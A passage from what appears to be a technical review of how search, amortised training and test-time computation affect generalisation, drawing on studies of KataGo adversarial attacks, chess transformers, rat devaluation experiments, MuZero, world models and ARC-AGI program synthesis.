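In an example outside mathematics, *VeriCUA* (2026) trained models to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The judge could run checks on the live system before giving its verdict, and RL helped it learn when to do so. After training on desktop software, two versions of the judge ranked first and second on unseen mobile and web tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. Each new environment came with its own tools for running checks, so the skill that transferred was deciding what to check. The evidence from these checks also helped on desktop tasks, where the judge agreed with the reference verdicts 74% of the time without checks and 82% of the time with up to two rounds of them.

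Findings from small models may not hold for the strongest current ones. Pang and Wang's base model solved 3.3% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, whereas Hu and colleagues report a score of 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *OMEGA* set its problems at about AIME's difficulty, so its low scores are not evidence of what current models can do. However, a perfect score on a standard test does not establish how a model would perform under a distribution shift.

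### Small changes to simple problems

One way to test a model with unknown training data is to change details that should not matter. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They varied only N and M, which changed neither the problem's structure nor its difficulty.

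GPT-4's accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100% depending on the numbers in the question. This happened whether the prompt asked the model to think carefully or to give only the answer. Voting over repeated attempts could not have fixed this, because the most common answer to the difficult versions was wrong. The models did well on similar questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, so they understood the words and could do the arithmetic.

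The study also included o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On a harder question about cousins, it was right almost every time, regardless of the numbers used, while most ordinary models did very badly. The smaller o1-mini scored close to zero, so reasoning training did not guarantee success. On a puzzle about overlapping groups of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy was below 60% with one number and above 80% with another. This is weaker evidence of fragility than GPT-4's results because the researchers may have made as few as 30 attempts with each number, so chance could explain much of the difference.

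In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), the published version of the study, Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that reasoning models clearly outperform ordinary ones, but that their performance still varies strongly between equivalent problems. The models they name, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, are now old. The method is still useful for testing newer models, but only with new questions, because the original ones have been public since 2024 and may have entered later training data.

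## Go and chess networks with and without search

Go and chess programs allow a cleaner comparison than language models. The same network can play with search on or off, and the search follows exact rules a programmer wrote, so any difference in play comes from inference-time compute. In Hex, Jones measured how well search and training substitute for each other in familiar positions. Researchers have since tested Go programs against opponents trained to exploit them, which is an adversarial shift. They have also tested chess networks on positions and rules absent from their training.

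### How a program searches

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when these tests began. Its neural network has two main outputs, usually called the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their weights. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Without search, KataGo picks its move from the policy network's probabilities alone.

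With search, KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, taking the move with the highest score each time.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
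3. It uses the new value estimate to update the average value of every position along the path.

On the program's own turns, the score of a move is

score = V + α × P × √n / (1 + m)

Here V is the average value of the positions explored after the move, and P is the move's probability from the policy network. The search has explored m positions through this move and n through all available moves combined, and the constant α controls how widely it explores. On the opponent's turns, the program looks for the replies that are worst for itself.

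Suppose α is 1 and n is 100. An untried move with a policy probability of 10% gets a bonus of 1, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.01. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, then concentrates on those whose continuations score well. Its budget is a number of visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before playing each move. When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

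If the search reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the exact result. Every other value in the tree is an estimate from the value network.

KataGo learns through self-play, as Jones's Hex agents did, so its policy network is an amortised version of its own search. Its value network learns to predict game results. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it searches with more than about 128 visits.

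### Passing too early

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training other Go networks, called adversaries, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass at the wrong time. In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use, and the adversary then passed and won. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three.

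A small amount of search greatly reduced this weakness. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% without search to 15.3% when KataGo had 8 visits per move. A stronger version of the adversary, which simulated KataGo's search when planning its own moves, still won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

The likely reason is that the mistake has consequences within two moves. If KataGo passes and its opponent then passes, the game ends, and the search uses the exact score instead of the value network's mistaken estimate. A search of a few positions can find this outcome.

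Wang and colleagues also defended KataGo with a hand-written rule that prohibited it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the rule created a smaller weakness, because KataGo now had to make a losing move in positions where passing was the only good option.

### A trap that survives search

They then trained a second adversary, the cyclic adversary, against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. It leads KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. The table gives its win rates against KataGo with and without the passing rule.

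| KataGo's visits per move | With the passing rule | Without the passing rule |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Not tested | 82% |
| 10 million | Not tested | 72% |

The results in the last two rows are less precise because they come from 50 games each, while the others come from at least 1,000. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

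The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level on a public server. It wins only by exploiting a specific weakness. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

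### Why more search helps only partly

In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary, its value network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed one move before the capture, when KataGo could no longer save the group.

To avoid the trap, the search must begin while the group can still escape, and it must look far enough ahead to reach positions that the value network correctly evaluates as dangerous. The network makes the same mistake on most of the positions in between. Because the search averages all the estimates that follow a move, a few correct ones have little effect at first. The policy network, which was trained on the same games, may also direct the search to other moves.

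Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to find a correct move in games it had lost. A Go expert chose ten positions, each from the last moment when KataGo could still have won, and the researchers increased the search from the 1,600 visits used in the original games. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

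This test is better evidence that search helps than the falling win rates are. More search makes KataGo better at judging positions, but it also makes KataGo harder to predict, because the adversary usually predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search. An earlier version of the adversary won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but lost some when it used an approximation that took less computation.

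The adversary can also adapt to search. The ten positions came from games against an older adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits per move, while the final adversary had trained against up to 131,072. In 25 of the adversary's wins from each setting, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.36 moves before the capture when it used little search and 8.36 moves before when it used ten million visits. If a search considers three plausible moves at every turn, looking two moves further ahead requires following nine times as many lines.

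Finally, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each position. It still chose a losing move every time. With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly because it would reach the end of every possible game, but a billion visits is already about 100 times the number typical in computer tournaments.

### Retraining the network

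The other remedy is to train the network against the attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

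In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring points of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can combine information from distant points directly.

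The table shows how new cyclic attacks did against each defence.

| Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions until December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Training on cyclic positions until May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% |

The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was trained with only 9% as much compute as that network. Changing the architecture to a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program trained only against copies of itself may never face this strategy.

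After nine rounds, the retrained network could beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time. New attacks still beat it, though they differed from the earlier ones mainly in details such as the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who had learned to defend against one attack would have had no trouble with the others, but the network's defence did not carry over. The retraining also seems to have somewhat weakened its ordinary play, because the original KataGo won 66% of games against the retrained version when both used 4,096 visits.

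Retraining was very effective against known attacks and adds no computation per move. Search does add computation, but it doesn't require anyone to know the attack in advance. One new adversary beat the network from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. Another exploited a completely different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it also became less effective as KataGo searched more. Neither retraining nor search reliably stopped the strongest cyclic attacks.

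Training and search may work better together. Giving the December 2023 network 16 times more search reduced the best cyclic adversary's win rate against it from 65% to 27%. Giving the original network about 2,400 times more search reduced its adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. The adversaries were trained separately, so this is not a matched comparison, but it suggests that search helps more when the network's estimates are less badly wrong.

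Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this directly by how quickly a program's win rate rises as it searches more, compared with the rise when it plays a copy of itself whose search is fixed. By this measure, none of their defended networks was strongly robust to the strongest adversaries.

They also cite ResTNet, another 2024 design, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. It beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and did better on a set of cyclic positions, but was still vulnerable. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, so that a program meets more strategies than its own, and updating the network while someone is looking for an exploit.

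### Chess without search

In chess, amortisation can replace search altogether. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which one processor would have taken about 24 years to compute. To play, the transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

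They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search. In the table, a 400-point rating difference means the stronger player should score about 91% of the points.

| Program | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
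| AlphaZero, both networks | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, both networks | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added more than 400 rating points to each program's better network. The transformer solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Memorization cannot explain its puzzle results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. But the transformer was still about 400 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from.

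The transformer did much worse against other programs online, with a rating of 2299. One possible reason is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the transformer has trouble finishing games it is winning. When several moves seem certain to win, it can switch between plans without completing any of them. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose among the winning moves, so the player did rely on search in those positions.

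The network also receives only the current position as input, so it cannot detect when a move will repeat an earlier position and risk a draw. More training on single positions could not fix this, because the missing information is in the game's history.

### Unfamiliar positions and different rules

In Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rules of movement and the goal stay the same, but memorised openings no longer apply. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer, a nine-million-weight network, on this variant, its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

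Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a larger set of tests. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from its training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

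The transformer made legal moves 100% of the time on familiar positions and at least 96% of the time on most unfamiliar ones, although nothing forced it to. It found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Its ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose the best one.

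They then had it play full games against versions of Stockfish weakened to different levels. It rated 115 points above the level 2 version in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Fischer random chess, so its expected score against that opponent would fall from roughly two-thirds of the points to one-third.

Against people and programs on Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in ordinary chess (1550) and Fischer random (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the change hurts both the transformer and its human opponents, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. A rating measures strength relative to opponents, so it can fail to show a loss that they share. These tests also isolate the effect of search less well than those on KataGo, because the transformer and Stockfish differ in other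 ways too.

A change of rules can leave a search program unable to play at all. In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Standard Stockfish cannot play Black because it is designed to checkmate a king, so the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version programmed with the rules of many variants. The transformer could play unmodified, and 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last in the tournament and won only 107 of 500 games. Search adapted far better than the transformer, but only after programmers had supplied the new rules and goal.

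### Looking ahead inside the network

A network can still compute future moves when search is turned off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The paper uses about 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela did not.

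Leela is a transformer that processes each chess square separately, as a language model does with tokens. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then copied the internal signals for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this greatly reduced the probability Leela gave the correct move, the original signals for that square must have mattered for choosing it.

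The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Replacing the signals for that square in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was equivalent, on average, to a drop from 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the second move back to the first, and they could identify the second move from the network's signals with 92% accuracy.

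Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help, so they do not conclude that Leela does so in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position. During training, the network had learned a procedure for looking ahead as well as facts about good positions. But it has a fixed number of layers, so unlike a tree search, it cannot look further ahead when a position requires it.

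Even when this procedure finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the correct move but the final layer did not. About 87% of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted its internal signals to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, had overridden a correct calculation.

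Search could usually correct this error. The kind of search used to train Leela put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles. This worked because the value network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy network's move in 97% of the puzzles. But in the cyclic positions in Go, the value network was also wrong, so searching further mostly produced more wrong estimates.

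The policy network's mistake still increased the amount of search needed. When Sandmann and colleagues took the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, the full program solved these puzzles with less search. The same change made the program worse on puzzles that the policy network already solved.

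## Planning and habit when rewards or environments change

Go and chess programs search with exact rules that a programmer wrote. An animal or a robot has no such rules, so it has to learn how its actions change the world before it can plan. If the world then changes, what it learned may no longer be true.

Learners differ in what they store. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, which is its estimate of the total reward that will eventually follow. A model-based learner stores a model of the environment, which covers where each action leads and how much reward each situation gives. It computes the value Q of an action when it needs it:

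Q(s, a) = the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × (the highest value available from s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The calculation stops at final situations, whose value is their reward. With enough experience of a stable environment, stored values approach the results of this calculation, so they are a form of amortisation.

### A reward disappears, then a passage changes

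Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, which contains a reward of 10, and the right door leads to room B, which contains a reward of 4. After long training, a model-free agent has stored a value of 10 for the left door and 4 for the right. A model-based agent has instead stored the layout and the contents of the rooms, but both agents go left.

Someone now empties room A and places each agent directly in it, so that both learn the reward has gone. The model-based agent recalculates. The left door leads to A, which is worth 0, and the right door leads to B, which is worth 4, so it goes right on its next trip. The model-free agent has corrected its value for room A, but the value of the left door is a separate number that changes only when the agent uses the door:

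new value = old value + α × (value of the room reached − old value)

With a learning rate α of 0.5, the first trip lowers the value of the left door from 10 to 5, and the second lowers it to 2.5. The agent prefers the right door only after these two wasted trips.

Now suppose room A still holds its reward, but the left door leads to an empty room C instead. Neither agent has seen the change. The model-based agent predicts a reward of 10, goes left and finds nothing. Planning for longer would not have helped, because it would have used the same wrong layout. If the model-based agent trusts its latest observation completely, one trip corrects its model and it then goes right. The model-free agent again needs two trips.

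The planner switched at once in the first case only because it had seen the empty room. Planning lets an agent apply new knowledge to every decision that depends on it, but only after the agent has learned what changed.

### Food that rats no longer want

Psychologists studied this difference in animals long before anyone built such agents. Edward Tolman proposed that a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular outcome (Drummond and Niv, 2024). If so, it should press less when it no longer wants the outcome, or when pressing no longer produces it. Edward Thorndike's rival theory, in which reward simply strengthens the action, predicts that the rat will keep pressing out of habit.

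Outcome devaluation tests the first of Tolman's predictions. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by feeding the rats before the test or by pairing the pellets with illness. During the test, the rats can press the lever again but get no pellets, so they cannot learn anything new about the food.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarizes the results of devaluation experiments in rats. Moderately trained rats pressed less for the devalued food, as a planner would, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. However, rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Visits to the food tray, the last step before the reward, also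 stayed sensitive, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Lesions in different brain regions disrupted the two kinds of control separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, remained sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

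Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates how uncertain each system's values are and acts on the more certain values. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because a single observation of an outcome immediately affects the value of every action that could lead to it. But a brain cannot search every possibility, so each further step of search adds some error. Stored values avoid that error but take more experience to become accurate.

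In the simulations, planning was more certain than stored values early in training. With more training, stored values became more certain than planning for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not for the visit to the tray, which is one step away. Adding a second action and a second food spread the same experience more thinly, which preserved planning's advantage. The simulations reproduced the pattern of the rat experiments but were not designed to match exact response rates, and they were built on the assumption that search adds error at each step.

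On this account, relying on habit is rational while the environment stays much the same, because habit then gives a better estimate than planning. But long training under stable conditions makes behavior habitual, and habitual control fails when an outcome loses its value.

### When people have to revise a route

Devaluation changes a reward but not the route to it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test for people that can change either the reward or the route. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, and each sequence ends in a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second picture onwards, with one change. In reward revaluation, the two rewards swap places. In transition revaluation, the two final pictures swap places, and each keeps its old reward. Participants then choose between the two opening pictures, which they have not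 seen since the change.

Both changes reverse the correct choice. A purely model-free learner would miss both changes, while a full planner would handle both equally well. When 58 people took a version of this test, they revised their preferences after both changes, but more after the rewards were swapped than after the pictures were. They also took longer to answer when the pictures were swapped.

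A kind of storage halfway between the two systems could explain this. The successor representation stores M(s, s′), the number of times a learner expects to reach situation s′ after starting from s, with distant visits usually counting for less. It combines these numbers with the current rewards R:

V(s) = the sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The successor representation amortises the prediction of where a route ends, but not the value of the ending. Suppose an opening picture leads, through a second picture, to a final picture worth 10. If the final picture's reward falls to 1, the formula gives the right value immediately. But if the second picture starts leading somewhere else, M still connects the opening picture to the old ending until the person goes through the new sequence from the beginning.

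People partly adjusted to the changed route, so they cannot have relied on the successor representation alone. A model that mixed it with full planning matched the results, but the model had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three average scores.

Stronger evidence came from a second experiment, in which people chose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward changed the best action in a middle room, and therefore the best first choice. People adjusted to this about as poorly as to a changed route, although they only had to learn about a reward. So the gap did not arise simply because new routes are harder to learn than new rewards.

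### Planning in training and planning at test

Researchers have often expected artificial planners to be similarly flexible. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for learned models, that model-free policies are more tightly tied to the reward they were trained on. Earlier experiments with MuZero, a DeepMind program, showed that having a model is not enough to make a planner flexible. MuZero plans with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but it learns its model, which predicts rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of actions.

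Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed search from different stages of MuZero's training and use. They tested the resulting variants on eight tasks, including video games, Go on a small board and controlling simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is an untrained agent's score and 100% is the full program's score.

| Where the agent used deeper search | Median score |
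|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes in training, and at test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, whose results the network had learned. Search at test time was crucial in only a few tasks, such as Go and swinging up a jointed arm.

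These agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on. To study a change of environment, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a game like Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different type. Search with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much search sharply lowered scores. Search with the game's exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

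Even a perfect model was not enough, because the search still relied on value estimates and suggested moves learned from the old mazes. In other tests on familiar tasks, a simpler search that ignored the suggested moves performed very badly even with the exact simulator, probably because the value estimates were least accurate for actions the agent rarely took. In the example with two doors, the planner avoided this problem by following every route to its end.

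### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a model-free agent that shared its code and network design. The first tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero scored 0.50 on unseen levels and the model-free agent scored 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third agent, which learned a model in training but did not plan with it, scored 0.45. Learning to predict, without any planning, could therefore account for nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over the model-free agent.

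The second test used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on its training tasks and on new ones.

| Number of training tasks | Agent | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | Model-free | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| 45 | Model-free | 55.9% | 10.8% |

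A new task changes the reward but not the physics, and a planner should handle that change best if it knows the new reward. The planner in the example had seen the new reward, whereas MuZero had learned to predict rewards from its old tasks and had to discover the new ones. Anand and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the failures: the training data covered mainly what the old tasks required, and the model may have over-represented the features that mattered for those tasks.

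Further training on the new tasks removed most of the failures. MuZero then succeeded 94.1% of the time in the version with 10 training tasks, compared with 80.1% for the model-free agent. In the version with 45 training tasks, the model-free agent did slightly better, at 78.1% compared with 76.7% for MuZero.

### A new goal in the same world

Recent experiments tell the planner its new goal, so that errors in its model can be separated from ignorance of the reward. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models, which are networks that predict the results of actions, on recordings of an agent pursuing one goal. It then tested the models on eight new tasks with the same physics. Each position and each action had appeared in the recordings, but many combinations were rare. In one case, the recordings showed an agent pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and the new task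 was to move around while avoiding the block.

All the types of model they tested had trouble with some of the new tasks. One cause lies in the recordings. If π(a | s) is the probability that the recorded agent took action a in situation s, a model can fit the recordings by learning only the average result of its behaviour:

average prediction for s′ = the sum over a of T(s, a, s′) × π(a | s)

This average does not depend on the action that a planner wants to evaluate. If the recorded agent always moved towards a distant block, the model could predict the approach correctly while ignoring the action. Nam and colleagues tested for this by changing the action and keeping the situation fixed. The models' predictions changed less where the recorded behaviour had been one-sided. A planner needs predictions that differ between actions to choose among them, though the smaller changes do not prove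 that the predictions were wrong.

Some failures came from misreading images, so the researchers also trained models on the exact positions of all the objects. Planning then worked as well as before, or better, on tasks that only required moving through free space. It got worse on every task that required touching objects, and prediction errors on those tasks often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

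### The same goal with different physics

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead kept the goal and altered the physics in eight ways, such as rotating the direction in which commands moved the agent or delaying their effect. With its original model, the planner scored an average of 0.267 out of 1.

The agent then kept training the part of its model that predicts the results of actions, using only its observations and no rewards. Over 500 episodes, the average best score rose to 0.678, and prediction error fell by an average of 83%. The planning procedure and the way it scored outcomes stayed the same, so the improvement came from correcting the model. The best score overstates typical performance because it uses the highest point for each change in physics. Averaged over the whole period, the score was 0.571.

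A model-free policy did worse after every change, even though it received the true rewards while it adapted. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, the best score was 0.729 when the agent kept its updates after each episode and 0.289 when it discarded them. Zhang and colleagues tested only single, lasting changes, and the agent might do badly if the old physics returned.

Old experience can also slow recovery. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, built an agent that discards its old data when its prediction error suddenly rises. After gravity doubled or the agent's motor strength halved, it recovered faster than an agent that kept training on all its data. In the main tests, Yang triggered this response at the moment of the change, but automatic detection produced the same gain when gravity doubled.

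### What planning can carry over

*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect planning to transfer between tasks that share the same physics. A planner only has to learn the physics and the rewards, because it works out the best action at test time, while a policy has to store the best action for every task. In one construction with |A| possible actions, the best action switches 2|A| times as the task varies. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree below |A| cannot switch that often.

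The planner in this theorem chooses how to explore, and its guarantee weakens if exploration covers some features of the environment poorly. The models in *AnyGoal* could not choose how to explore, because they learned from recordings of one goal.

Training does not always have to cover every combination, however. Nam and colleagues prove that a correctly learned model can handle new combinations if each part of the next situation depends on only a few quantities, and the values of those quantities have appeared together in training. When an agent moves through free space, its next position depends on its current position and its command, wherever the block is. When the agent touches the block, the block's movement depends on both positions and the command, so a new combination may require a prediction unlike any in training.

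A planner can therefore adapt to a new goal or reward if it has the new objective and its model is accurate along the routes that objective requires. Its model of what actions do comes from training, as do any value estimates it uses to cut the search short. More search can sometimes make up for poor value estimates, but it cannot detect a change in what actions do. The planner needs new observations for that, and its advantage over a habit is that a few of them can correct many decisions at once.

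## Abstract grid puzzles solved by program search or by retraining at test time

The planners faced one change at a time in a world they had trained in. In ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, every puzzle has its own rule. Each puzzle gives the solver usually three to six pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to mirror the picture and paint every shape green. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells, each in one of ten colours.

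ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, scores systems on private puzzles that are meant to differ from all the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

A new rule is a structural shift, even if it only combines familiar operations in an unfamiliar way. But unlike most problems in earlier sections, each puzzle comes with solved examples, so a solver can test a guess against them before answering.

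Program search writes short programs, runs them on a puzzle's example inputs and keeps one that produces the right outputs. Test-time fine-tuning briefly trains a network on the puzzle's example input-output pairs, and the network then produces the answer grid directly. A reasoning model considers possible rules in a chain of thought, which can be very long. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

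### Seven tasks left out of training

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, generated all the training data for a small experiment to be sure that the test rules were new. The 14 training tasks included flipping a grid, painting its shapes green, moving everything one column to the right, and some pairs of these operations. The 7 test tasks used the same basic operations in new combinations, such as a move to the right followed by painting. Some needed much longer programs than any in training, so the test mixed a structural shift with a difficulty shift.

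Ouellette's main system, GridCoder 2, writes programs in a purpose-built language of 34 operations. Changing every coloured cell to red, for example, takes four instructions. The first lists which cells are black, the second uses that list to choose a colour for each cell, the third deletes the list, and the last paints the grid.

GridCoder 2 runs each instruction as soon as it has written it. A small transformer reads the result and the target grid, then gives a probability to each possible next instruction. The probability of a whole program is the product of these:

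P(program) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Execution-guided program synthesis always extends the most probable unfinished program. If the most likely first instruction doesn't lead to a solution, the search moves to a program with a less likely beginning. It ends when a program produces the target grid or time runs out.

Each system had three minutes per puzzle and attempted ten puzzles for each test task.

| System | How it used the time | Puzzles solved |
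|---|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | Searched over programs and saw the result of each instruction | 80% |
| The original GridCoder | Searched over programs without seeing intermediate results | 43% |
| GridCoder 2 without search | Ran only the most probable instruction at each step | 10% |
| Test-time fine-tuning | Trained on three example pairs, then voted over eight predicted grids | 10% |

Turning off the search in GridCoder 2 lowered its score from 80% to 10%. This is a matched comparison because the network's weights and the feedback it received stayed the same. The network's first choice was usually wrong on a new combination, but the right instructions were often among its other suggestions. When the search ran out of suggestions, it restarted and raised the probability of some instructions at random. This solved three more puzzles that the search could not solve with the network's own suggestions.

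The effect of the feedback is harder to judge, because the original GridCoder also used a different network and a language with more specialised operations. Feedback plausibly helps for the same reason that written steps helped in the string experiments by Liang, Yuan and Zhou. Once a program has painted the shapes green, the remaining problem may be a simple shift, which the network was trained on.

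The fine-tuned network was trained on four times as many pairs of grids as GridCoder 2, but not on any programs. GridCoder 2 was also trained on correct programs, one instruction at a time. This extra information was not enough by itself, since GridCoder 2's network scored only 10% without search.

### What checking can and cannot rule out

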